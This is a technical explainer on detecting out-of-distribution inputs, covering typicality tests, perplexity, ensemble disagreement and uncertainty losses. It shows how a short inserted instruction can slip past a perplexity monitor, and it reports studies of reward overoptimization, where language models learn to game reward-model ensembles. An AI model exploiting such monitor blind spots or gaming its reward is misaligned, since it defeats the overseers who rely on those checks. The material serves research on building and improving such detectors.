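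Other researchers blame the models rather than the entropy. They argue that if no image could come from both sources, a perfect model would give every house number a probability of zero and therefore an infinite loss. Because the actual losses were low, they conclude that the models must be imperfect. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor fit may be part of the problem, and they cite work suggesting that these networks mostly learn low-level features common to all images. They did not measure how much each component contributes, because entropy is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data.

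The two explanations are compatible, since the identity holds for both good and bad models. A better model might have a larger divergence on house numbers, but the divergence would have to grow by more than one bit per dimension before their loss exceeded that of in-distribution images. Better models therefore may not solve the problem when the foreign source is simple. One workaround is to estimate how predictable the input is, using a second model or a measure of complexity, and correct the loss for it (see "Checking against something outside the model").

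### Typical inputs and a two-sided test

If some out-of-distribution inputs have unusually low losses, a detector could flag losses that are either unusually high or unusually low. This approach is based on the typical set, the set of outcomes whose average surprise is close to the entropy of the source.

In 100 tosses of the 90% coin, the single most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so together they have a probability of 13%. Getting ten tails is therefore much more likely than getting none.

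Formally, a sequence of *N* outcomes belongs to the typical set if its average surprise is within a small margin ε of the entropy:

|−(1/*N*) log p(*x*₁, …, *x*_N) − H(*p*)| ≤ ε.

With a margin of 0.1 bits, the typical set for 100 tosses contains the sequences with 7 to 13 tails, which have a total probability of 76%. For 1,000 tosses and the same margin, the typical set has a total probability of about 99.9%. The all-heads sequence is never in the set, because its average surprise of 0.152 bits per toss is more than 0.1 below 0.469.

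The same thing happens with continuous data. If 3,072 values each follow an independent bell curve with standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the centre, where every value is 0. But nearly all samples lie about √3,072, or 55, from the centre, because there is vastly more space at that distance. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that image models behave similarly. It notes that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, even though it gives house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. The loss figures fit this account, since a divergence of at least 1,020 bits means that the chance of the model generating a typical house number is roughly 2^−1,020 or less.

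Their typicality test works on a batch of *M* inputs:

1. Average the loss over the training data, as an estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw many batches of *M* familiar inputs from data held out of training. For each batch, measure the gap between its average loss and the estimate.
3. Set the threshold so that 99% of these gaps fall below it.
4. Flag a new batch if its average loss differs from the estimate by more than the threshold, in either direction.

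The table shows the percentage of foreign batches that the test flagged for four Glow models. In these cases, the test flagged at most 2% of familiar batches.

| Glow trained on | Foreign batches | *M* = 2 | *M* = 10 | *M* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
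| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

This is a large improvement on a one-sided threshold, but it depends on large batches. In the second and third rows, most foreign pairs went unflagged. A batch of 25 is easier to detect because averaging cancels the variation between individual images, as long as all 25 come from the same foreign source. A monitor usually has to judge inputs one at a time, and a single foreign image among 24 familiar ones would barely change the average.

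The test also fails completely when a foreign source has the same average loss as the training data, as the repeating coin pattern does. Nalisnick and colleagues found two real examples. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the distribution of losses on CIFAR images peaked at nearly the same value as the distribution on faces. The average loss on the CIFAR images was even closer to the training average than the average loss on new faces was, so no threshold could have rejected the CIFAR images without also rejecting the faces.

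The other example was a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, for which the test flagged only 1% of batches from NotMNIST, a set of pictures of letters, at every batch size. With a VAE trained on the same clothing pictures, the test flagged 99% of NotMNIST batches of two. Whether the test detects a foreign source thus depends on the model as well as the data, and a developer can't know in advance which foreign sources it will miss. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain this weakness with their identity. The test accounts for the entropy of the training source but not that of the incoming data, so a drop in entropy can cancel a rise in divergence.

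### A density that changes with the encoding

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection, which applies even if the model is perfect and the data are unlimited. When inputs are continuous, a density is an amount of probability per unit of space, so it depends on the units and coordinates that describe the inputs. If *f* is a reversible re-encoding, the new density is

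p_new(*f*(*x*)) = p(*x*) / |det *f* ′(*x*)|,

where the denominator is the factor by which *f* stretches space around *x*. Stretching a region lowers the density there and squeezing it raises the density, though no information has changed.

Suppose a factory makes cubes whose edge length *s* is between 1 and 3 cm, with probability density *s*/4. An inspector could record each cube's edge length, face area or volume.

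| Cube | Density by edge | Density by face area | Density by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm edge | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 3 cm edge | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.028 |

A detector that flags low density would reject the smallest cubes if the inspector recorded edge lengths and the largest if the inspector recorded volumes, even though the cubes are the same and all three densities are exactly right.

As the middle column illustrates, under weak assumptions any continuous distribution can be re-encoded so that its density is 1 everywhere. Every input then has the same loss, so a density threshold can't tell them apart. The typicality test also accepts every batch, because every loss equals the average. Le Lan and Dinh also show that re-encoding can give the inputs any ranking, including the reverse of the original.

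Low density is therefore not the same as being anomalous, and any success in equating the two depends partly on the choice of encoding. This doesn't mean that pixel densities must fail. One could argue that pixels are the natural description of an image, and that nobody uses encodings built to defeat a detector. Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data, whether an input counts as an anomaly should not depend on its encoding. Density thresholds violate this principle, so Le Lan and Dinh conclude that researchers should state the assumptions that make an encoding suitable.

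The objection applies only to continuous inputs. A sequence of coin tosses has a probability, not a density, and writing "1" for heads and "0" for tails leaves that probability unchanged. Text is also discrete, so re-encoding can't reverse the ranking of two texts by total probability. Splitting the texts into different tokens can still change their perplexity, because perplexity is averaged per token. The entropy problem also affects discrete inputs, as the coin example shows.

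### Perplexity and the dilution of short anomalies

A language model gives an exact probability for a text, so its perplexity can be used as a detector. But perplexity also depends on the entropy of the text, so the detector may miss some unusual inputs. Boilerplate and repeated phrases are easy to predict and can have low perplexity even if the training data contains few documents like them, much like the images of a single colour.

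Averaging over tokens causes another problem. Suppose a familiar text of 500 tokens has a surprise of 2 nats per token (nats are the units of surprise with natural logarithms). Its perplexity is exp(2), or 7.4. Now replace 10 of the tokens with a very strange instruction that has a surprise of 10 nats per token. The average becomes

(490 × 2 + 10 × 10) / 500 = 2.16,

and the perplexity rises only to 8.7. Ordinary documents can easily differ by more than this, so a threshold high enough to accept most of them would probably accept the altered text too.

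A detector could instead use the highest surprise of any single token, but familiar texts also contain surprising tokens, such as rare names and numbers. If one in a thousand tokens in familiar text has a surprise of at least 10 nats, independently of the others, about 39% of familiar 500-token texts contain at least one such token. Scoring short windows of text is a compromise, but a long document has many windows, each of which could raise a false alarm.

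In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty for detectors that average a model's internal features over all the tokens in a text. In their toy example, each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while each foreign text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so a detector can't tell them apart from the averages, although it could from the individual tokens. Their AP-OOD method learns how much weight to give each token before comparing a text with the training data.

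### How well perplexity separates texts

Hofmann and colleagues tested perplexity on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on a large public collection of text called the Pile. They compared text from the Pile with text from five other sources.

| Foreign text | AUROC of perplexity | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' annual reports | 0.48 | 87% |
| 4chan posts | 0.65 | 73% |
| Clinical notes | 0.86 | 65% |
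| Articles about long COVID | 0.90 | 69% |
| Twitter posts | 0.99 | 3% |

Perplexity almost perfectly separated the Twitter posts but was no better than guessing on annual reports, plausibly because annual reports contain a lot of standard wording, which would lower their entropy. The experiment didn't test this explanation. The long COVID articles are another case of a good AUROC with a poor FPR@95.

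Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.78, against 0.65 to 0.69 for three established but more elaborate methods that use the model's internal features. AP-OOD reached 0.87, but its average FPR@95 was 56%, only slightly better than perplexity's 59%. These results come from one small model and five sources. Hofmann and colleagues warn that large language models pose further difficulties because their training data is often secret and covers an enormous range of text. The section "A side-by-side test on language-model failures" covers Feng and colleagues' test of perplexity on harmful conversations.

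A detector can also use the perplexity of a model's output instead of its input. Hofmann and colleagues credit this baseline to Ren and colleagues, who found it to be inherently limited. A model tends to write text to which it assigns a high probability, so its output may have a low perplexity even when the input is strange. For example, when Ren and colleagues gave CNN articles to a model trained to summarise BBC news, it often produced the sentence "All images are copyrighted". That sentence is useless as a summary, but it could easily have a low perplexity.

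Hofmann and colleagues measured output perplexity for a summariser trained on the same kind of BBC articles. The AUROC was 0.83 for Reddit posts and 0.78 for chat dialogues, but only 0.42 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, because the summaries of those articles tended to have lower perplexity than the summaries of BBC articles. Internal features did much better on average. For an English-to-French translation model, perplexity was competitive with internal features, with an average AUROC of 0.72, but the results ranged from 0.45 on legal texts to 0.91 on film subtitles and texts about computing.

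Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the data that more training wouldn't remove. An English sentence has few good French translations, so a spread-out prediction can indicate that the sentence is unfamiliar. Summarization has the entropy problem in its outputs, because an article has many good summaries and the model spreads its probability across them even when the article is familiar.

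### Perplexity and the training corpus

Researchers often use perplexity to estimate how unfamiliar a text is to a model when they don't have access to its training data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, a study of how language models represent true and false statements, and they checked the assumption on OLMo, a language model whose training data is public. They altered a set of simple true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, changing the word order to imitate the film character Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. For each version of the set, they compared OLMo's average perplexity with how often the statements' six-token sequences appeared in Dolma, its pretraining corpus.

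The correlation was −0.69, so versions with more common wording tended to have lower perplexity. This evidence is limited because the analysis used only 12 points, each an average over a whole version of the dataset. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to −0.9. A correlation between averages is also weak evidence about individual statements, which a detector has to judge. The perplexities came from an OLMo model further trained to follow instructions, while the counts came only from the pretraining corpus.

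Haller and colleagues also found some support for using perplexity as a warning of errors. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones based on a model's internal activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, but the AUROC fell as the alterations raised the average perplexity. They saw the same trend when they asked the model directly whether a statement was correct and measured the probability of each answer.

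Negation was an exception. Changing "is" to "is not" reverses whether a statement is true, but it left the average perplexity unchanged because the negated sentences were still ordinary English. The probes still worked on them, but the model's direct answers became noticeably less accurate, and a perplexity threshold would not have flagged the change.

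## Disagreement among models and the two kinds of uncertainty

A model's loss can be high because it has not yet learned something or because there is nothing more to learn. A model that correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has a loss of 1 bit on every toss. A model with no data on a two-headed coin that also gives heads a 50% chance has the same loss on the first toss. The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, because more data would not reduce it, while the uncertainty about the two-headed coin is epistemic, because a few tosses would reduce it. An OOD detector needs to pick out the epistemic kind. Researchers often estimate it by training several models and measuring how much their predictions disagree.

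### The noisy TV

This problem came up early in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Some researchers add a bonus for surprising results so that the agent explores. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines the bonus as the error of a model that learns to predict the results of the agent's actions. As the model improves on familiar places, the bonus there shrinks and the agent moves on to new ones.

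This scheme fails where the environment is random, because the bonus there never disappears, however good the model becomes. The standard example is a television showing static. The model can't predict the next frame, so the agent can collect bonuses indefinitely by staying in front of the screen.

Burda and colleagues tried this in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward for reaching a goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the goal, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The researchers had not seen the problem in their earlier experiments on video games.

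*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work and credits him with the first remedy, rewarding the agent for reductions in prediction error rather than for the error itself. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares two of Schmidhuber's 1991 rewards on a grid where half the cells are predictable and half show new random pixels at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the model's error on the predictable cells was 7.1 with one reward, about the same as the lowest possible error on the random cells, and 2.9 with the other.

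*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of high prediction error: too little similar training data, randomness, a model that is too limited or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the lack of similar data makes an input unfamiliar. The paper's remedy, random network distillation (RND), changes what the model predicts. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and another network learns to predict that list. The same observation always produces the same list, so a large error is better evidence of unfamiliarity. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that explore without task rewards, warns that RND can still suffer from the noisy TV problem, plausibly because each frame of static is a new observation.

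Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, reward disagreement instead of error. They train five models to predict what happens next and use the variance of the five predictions as the bonus. The models may disagree about static at first, but after enough frames each one predicts the average frame, a uniform grey. The predictions converge and the bonus fades, although every model still has a large error. A detector can also compute disagreement without knowing the outcome or the label, which it would need to compute surprise.

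### Splitting the entropy in two

For classifiers, a standard formula separates disagreement from the rest of the uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble has *M* members, member *m* gives the classes the probabilities *p*ₘ, and *p̄* is the average of these predictions. Then

H(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ H(*p*ₘ) + I.

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members' predictions, which researchers interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The term I is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, which they interpret as epistemic uncertainty. It equals the average divergence KL(*p*ₘ‖*p̄*) of the members' predictions from their average, so it is zero only when all members make the same prediction.

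The table shows three pairs of cat-dog classifiers, with entropies in bits.

| Probability of "cat" from each member | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Disagreement (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Two models that both give 0.5 have the same average prediction as two that give 0.99 and 0.01, so any score that uses only the average gives both pairs the same value. Their disagreement scores differ by 0.92 bits. If two models both give 0.99 and the photograph shows a dog, they are wrong, with a surprise of 6.6 bits, but their total entropy and disagreement are both low, as they would be for an easy photograph.

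The names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can also mislead. The mean member entropy measures how evenly the members spread probability across the classes, whatever the reason. Suppose neither member has learned anything relevant to foxes, and both give a fox a probability of 0.5 for each class. The formula then counts all of their uncertainty as aleatoric, even though it comes from a lack of relevant training. This could easily happen, since unfamiliar photographs often leave a classifier's logits close together. Only total entropy would flag such a fox, because the members agree.

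### Three ways to get several predictions

In principle, the members should come from the posterior, a probability distribution over a network's possible weights given the training data. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network of useful size, so researchers approximate it.

- A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five by default, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. Every network trains on all the data. Giving each one a random resample, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, made the results worse.
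- Dropout sampling needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and dropout sampling continues to do so afterwards. The developer runs the same input through the network several times and compares the predictions.
- A Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on the trained weights, narrow in directions where a change in the weights quickly raises the loss and wide in directions where it hardly matters. The developer then draws several sets of weights from this curve.

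Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that deep ensembles matched or significantly outperformed dropout sampling. They also questioned whether dropout approximates the posterior, because a posterior depends on the training data and developers often fix the dropout rate in advance. Developers can also train a single network to estimate its epistemic uncertainty directly (see "Why a model's report of its own surprise is weak evidence").

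### Whether members differ where data are missing

All of these methods assume that ensemble members agree where they have data and disagree where they don't. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) gives the usual reasoning. Members start from different weights and see the data in a different order, so their predictions differ on unseen inputs. Training on those inputs brings the predictions together.

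Training encourages the agreement by pulling every member towards the same label, but the usual training loss doesn't reward members for disagreeing anywhere. Their disagreement on unseen inputs comes from their random starting weights. The things members share, usually their design and data and often a pretrained network, can reduce it. By Ulmer and Cinà's theorem, any disagreement that remains levels off as one input value becomes more extreme.

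Reward models provide a more realistic test of the premise. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and it scores a language model's answers. Developers use these scores to train the language model, and its answers then drift away from the ones the reward model learned from.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. On familiar data from a Reddit summarisation task, the 25 largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs chose a different favourite among 16 candidate summaries more than half the time. This is weak evidence on its own, because the candidates may be almost equally good. Stronger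 evidence is that the reward models' rankings of the language model's summaries became less correlated as training changed those summaries. The correlation fell most when training allowed the language model to drift furthest, and it fell further between reward models with different pretraining. These results support, to some extent, the premise that models disagree more on unfamiliar data, especially when they share less of their training.

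### Errors that every member shares

If the reward models in an ensemble make different mistakes, their disagreement can protect a language model's training from the flaws of any one of them. Without this protection, the language model learns to give bad answers that score well, which is called overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The scores in this table are invented, and the penalty subtracted from the mean is half the variance.

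| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Bad answer that all models overrate | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ranking by the mean puts the answer that one model overrates above the good answer. The two cautious rules correct this, but no rule corrects the error that all five models share.

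Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained ensembles of five smaller ones on its preferences. When a language model generated many answers and the ensemble picked the best, both cautious rules eliminated overoptimization. With a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, ensembles improved the final quality by up to about 75% over a single reward model. When the scores instead guided further training of the language model, the cautious rules alone only reduced overoptimization, but adding a small penalty for drifting from the original language model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

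The same experiments show why the caution is needed, since optimizing the mean score led the language model towards answers on which the reward models disagreed. When the language model trained on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance among the reward models grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. With a variance penalty, the variance rose by only about 20%.

These results depend on the ensemble members making different mistakes. The members shared the same pretrained network and data, and differed only in the starting weights of their last layer and the order of the examples. The large reward model was also a neural network, so similar networks may have learned its preferences more easily than they would learn people's.

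Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human judgements and were less optimistic. On the Reddit summaries, they used the largest reward models to choose the best of many candidates, then had a still larger one compare the winner with the language model's ordinary output. It preferred the winner 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had chosen it, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining had, and 90% when the ensemble's members had been pretrained separately.

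But some errors appeared in every ensemble member. In the training data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of answers contained lists, with similar shares among the preferred and rejected answers. After training against an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately, roughly half of the assistant's answers contained lists. Three of the five members produced a similar rise when used alone. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length. On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer chances to be wrong.

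These outputs were far from the training data, but the ensemble's uncertainty did not rise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Comparing the number of lists in the outputs with the number in the training data could have caught the problem.

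Later work tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three last layers instead of training three whole models. The two designs performed about equally well, again as scored by a larger reward model. But the three last layers all use the same features, so this design offers no obvious protection against errors in those features.

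Making models larger can also reduce their disagreement. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) studies ensembles whose members are themselves averages of many models. If the predictions of independently drawn models have a standard deviation of 0.3 on some input, the averages of 100 such models have a standard deviation of only 0.03. In the paper's experiments with random forests, which average many decision trees, disagreement between forests shrank towards zero as the number of trees per forest grew. The paper raises the concern that a large neural network may also act as an implicit ensemble, in which case disagreement among large networks would shrink even on inputs that none of them has learned about. The forest experiments show that averaging has this effect, but they don't show that large networks work like forests. "A side-by-side test on language-model failures" covers a test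 of an ensemble of language-model monitors.

### Whether epistemic uncertainty vanishes with more data

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be the wrong score for OOD detection:

1. As in-distribution data become unlimited, the posterior collapses onto a single setting of the weights.
2. Only one model then remains plausible, so there is no disagreement about any input, including a photograph of an airplane given to a cat-dog classifier.
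3. Airplanes are still out-of-distribution. Epistemic uncertainty therefore measures something else.

They illustrate this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. They trained only a linear layer on top of features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18, and used a Laplace approximation for that layer's weights. As they added training data, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, until it was about as good as with a single fitted model that has no epistemic uncertainty.

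One reply is that the collapse depends on the kind of model. Suppose we fit a straight line to *n* points with *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the line's prediction at *x* = 5 is about 244/*n*. This shrinks to zero as *n* grows, even though no data point is near 5, because we have assumed that the same line holds there.

Now add one ReLU unit, so that the model is

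*f*(*x*) = *a* + *bx* + *w* · max(0, *x* − 3).

The new term is 0 for every training point, so the data provide no information about *w*. If the developer's initial assumption (the prior) gives *w* a standard deviation of 1, that standard deviation stays at 1 however much data arrives. At *x* = 5 the term equals 2*w*, so its standard deviation is 2.

| Training points | Uncertainty at *x* = 5, straight line | Uncertainty at *x* = 5, with the ReLU unit |
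|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.56 | 2.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 2.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2.00 |

The first step of the argument therefore isn't true of every model. Unlimited data determine what a model should predict where the data are, but a flexible model's predictions elsewhere can remain undetermined. The experiment by Li and colleagues is closer to the straight-line case, because a linear layer on fixed features has only about 1,500 weights and ordinary photographs provide information about most of them. It shows that the collapse can happen in practice, but the uncertainty of a whole network might not vanish in the same way.

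Even if the uncertainty remains in theory, an ensemble may fail to represent it. The loss doesn't depend on *w*, so training on the loss alone leaves *w* at its random starting value in each member, and the members disagree at *x* = 5. But many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. This would bring *w* to 0 in every member, so the members would agree at *x* = 5 even though the true posterior still had a standard deviation of 2.

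One remedy is to add a different fixed random function to each member. Each member learns to cancel its function where there are data, but the functions still differ elsewhere. Burda and colleagues show that the error in RND can be read as the variance of such an ensemble. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) builds on this idea with many random functions instead of one, and reports that this made exploration more reliable.

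A version of the vanishing argument also applies to RND, because a powerful enough training method might find a network that matches the random one on every input, leaving no error anywhere. To test this, Burda and colleagues trained a network on handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as the network trained on more examples of it, so the network had not learned to match the random one everywhere. This suggests that ordinary training doesn't inevitably eliminate the error, though one test on simple digits can't establish how large models behave.

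The reply also has a drawback, because the uncertainty that remains far from the data comes entirely from the prior. A developer who chooses a wide prior will get more warnings about airplanes, but probably also more about blurred cats that the classifier labels correctly. A flexible last layer also can't help if an airplane and a dog have the same features, since every possible last layer then gives them the same label. And an ensemble's disagreement only measures differences in labels, so if every classifier that fits the training photographs would call a certain airplane a cat, an ensemble of them will agree on "cat".

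## Why a model's report of its own surprise is weak evidence

Confidence, perplexity and ensemble disagreement are all self-reports, meaning signs of unfamiliarity that come only from a model's own outputs or weights. A chatbot's statement that it is 90% sure of an answer is another. There is a general argument for giving self-reports less weight than a comparison with something outside the model:

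1. The self-report comes from the same learned function as the answer.
2. Training corrects that function only on training data.
3. The self-report has therefore had the least correction on unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones it should flag.

### How well the argument holds up

Premise 1 is exactly true of confidence, entropy and energy, which are all computed from the logits that determine the answer. Developers can add a separate output for uncertainty, but it usually relies on the same features as the answer. An ensemble contains several functions, but they usually learn from the same data.

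Because a model's answer and its warning come from the same model, they can fail together. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20% of a set of unfamiliar photographs, and its warning score fails to flag 20% of the full set. If the failures are independent, 4% of the photographs get a wrong answer and no warning, but the figure could be as high as 20% if the same misleading feature causes both failures.

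Premise 2 is true of ordinary training, but developers can also train on foreign examples, as Outlier Exposure does with a separate set of outliers. The paper's abstract, quoted in the LessWrong thread *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution* (discussed below), claims that detectors then recognise anomalies they never trained on. But those outliers are now training data, so the premise still applies to inputs unlike both the original data and the outliers.

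The step to the conclusion is more open to dispute, because a report can be right even if training never corrected it. The cat-dog classifier labels the blurred cat correctly despite never training on blurred photographs, and uncertainty might generalise in the same way. Some evidence suggests it does. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that models were less confident on foreign inputs without being trained to be. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa, who lightly fine-tuned language models to detect when someone had tampered with their internal activations. On concepts left out of the fine-tuning, the models were up to 95.5% accurate, with no false alarms.

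A model's self-reports can carry information about unfamiliar inputs. But researchers learned this by testing on inputs they already knew were unfamiliar, and good results on one kind of unfamiliar input don't guarantee good results on another.

An alarm can also be much more informative than its absence. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs also accepted 66.5% of foreign ones. If half of all inputs are foreign, an alarm raises the chance that a photograph is foreign from 50% to 87%, while acceptance lowers it only to 41%.

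### What a loss can reward

Training a model to report its uncertainty accurately works for ordinary probabilities on data like the training data. The usual training loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss only by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61, while a forecast of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.76.

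Epistemic uncertainty is harder to express because it is uncertainty about the probability itself. A model needs a second-order prediction, which is a distribution over possible probabilities. For a coin, this is a curve showing how plausible each bias is, and a narrower curve means less epistemic uncertainty. Several research groups have trained single networks to output such curves directly.

A coin known to be fair and a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 both have a 0.5 probability of landing heads on one toss. If a loss compares a curve with a single toss, any given curve therefore has the same expected loss for both coins. A narrow curve that minimises the expected loss for the fair coin also minimises it for the unknown one, so the loss can't favour a narrow curve for the first coin and a wide curve for the second.

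The same reasoning applies in general. Let *Q* be the true belief, *Q̂* the reported curve and *p̄* the average of the probabilities under *Q*. The expected loss is

Σ *p̄*(*y*) L(*Q̂*, *y*),

where the sum runs over the outcomes *y*. This depends on *Q* only through its average, so two beliefs with the same average always favour the same reports.

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) studied the losses that researchers were using, including a type that averages the ordinary loss over the reported curve. For the unknown coin, a flat curve correctly represents the model's ignorance but has an expected loss of 1, while a curve concentrated entirely at 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69. A model trained on this type of loss therefore does best by reporting complete certainty, however few tosses it has seen.

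The usual remedy is a penalty, with strength λ, for curves that differ from a flat one. Bengs and colleagues simulated this with a squared-error loss and measured the entropy of the best curve, which is 0 for complete certainty and about 10 bits for a flat curve. The table shows their averages after 1,000 tosses. For comparison, the last row gives the result of a standard Bayesian calculation from a flat prior.

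| | Fair coin | Coin with 5% heads |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |
| λ = 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| λ = 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| λ = 10 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| Bayesian calculation | 6.0 | 4.8 |

The reported uncertainty depends mostly on λ, which the developer chooses. A λ of 0.5 gives the right answer for the fair coin and a λ of 0.1 for the biased one, but neither is right for both. To choose the right λ, the developer would need to know the coin's bias, which is what the model is meant to learn.

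Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for a better loss in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* and concluded that there seems to be no strictly proper one for second-order predictions. Their theorems cover two broad classes of loss, which they concede are not entirely exhaustive. The argument about averages is enough to rule out a strictly proper loss among all those that judge a report by single outcomes.

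The theorems also include a stronger claim, that no loss in these classes is even weakly proper. A loss is weakly proper if reporting the true belief never scores worse than reporting another. The claim seems too strong for the first class as written. With two outcomes, the squared error of the curve's average belongs to that class and is weakly proper. But this loss doesn't depend on the curve's width, so it doesn't reward a model for reporting its epistemic uncertainty accurately.

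Bengs and colleagues argue that the failure occurs because training scores a distribution over probabilities against outcomes. Scoring it properly would require the probabilities themselves, which nobody can observe. They conclude that learning epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, which then influences how much uncertainty the model reports.

### Predicting pairs of answers

The two coins do differ over two tosses.

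| | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| First toss is heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both tosses are heads | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Second is heads, given that the first was | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The 1/3 is the average of θ² over all biases θ from 0 to 1. Unlike a toss of the fair coin, the first toss of the unknown coin gives evidence about the coin's bias, and therefore about the second toss.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. Each training input comes with two independent answers, such as labels from two people, and the model learns to predict both. It sees the first answer when predicting the second, which the paper compares to a student peeking at someone else's work. An expert gains nothing by peeking, so the amount that the first answer changes the prediction indicates how much the model doesn't know. For an answer *y*, the measure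 is

V(*y*) = p(*y*) × [p(*y* again | *y* first) − p(*y*)].

This is 0 for heads on the fair coin and 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12 for heads on the unknown coin, which is the variance of the unknown coin's bias. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the predictions of pairs are calibrated, meaning that pairs occur as often as predicted, V equals the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true one.

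The method can also reveal a failure that an ensemble would miss. Suppose half of all coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart. It gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is correct on average across the coins. If every ensemble member has the same limitation, they all predict 0.5 and show no disagreement. But two tosses of the same coin are both heads 41% of the time on average, so V is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, the square of the 0.4 gap between the model's prediction and each coin's true probability of heads.

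Johnson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images in which more than 50 people labeled each image. The aim was to predict the share of people who would choose each label. They also made a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the middle of each image. The table compares each method's prediction of its own squared error with its actual squared error.

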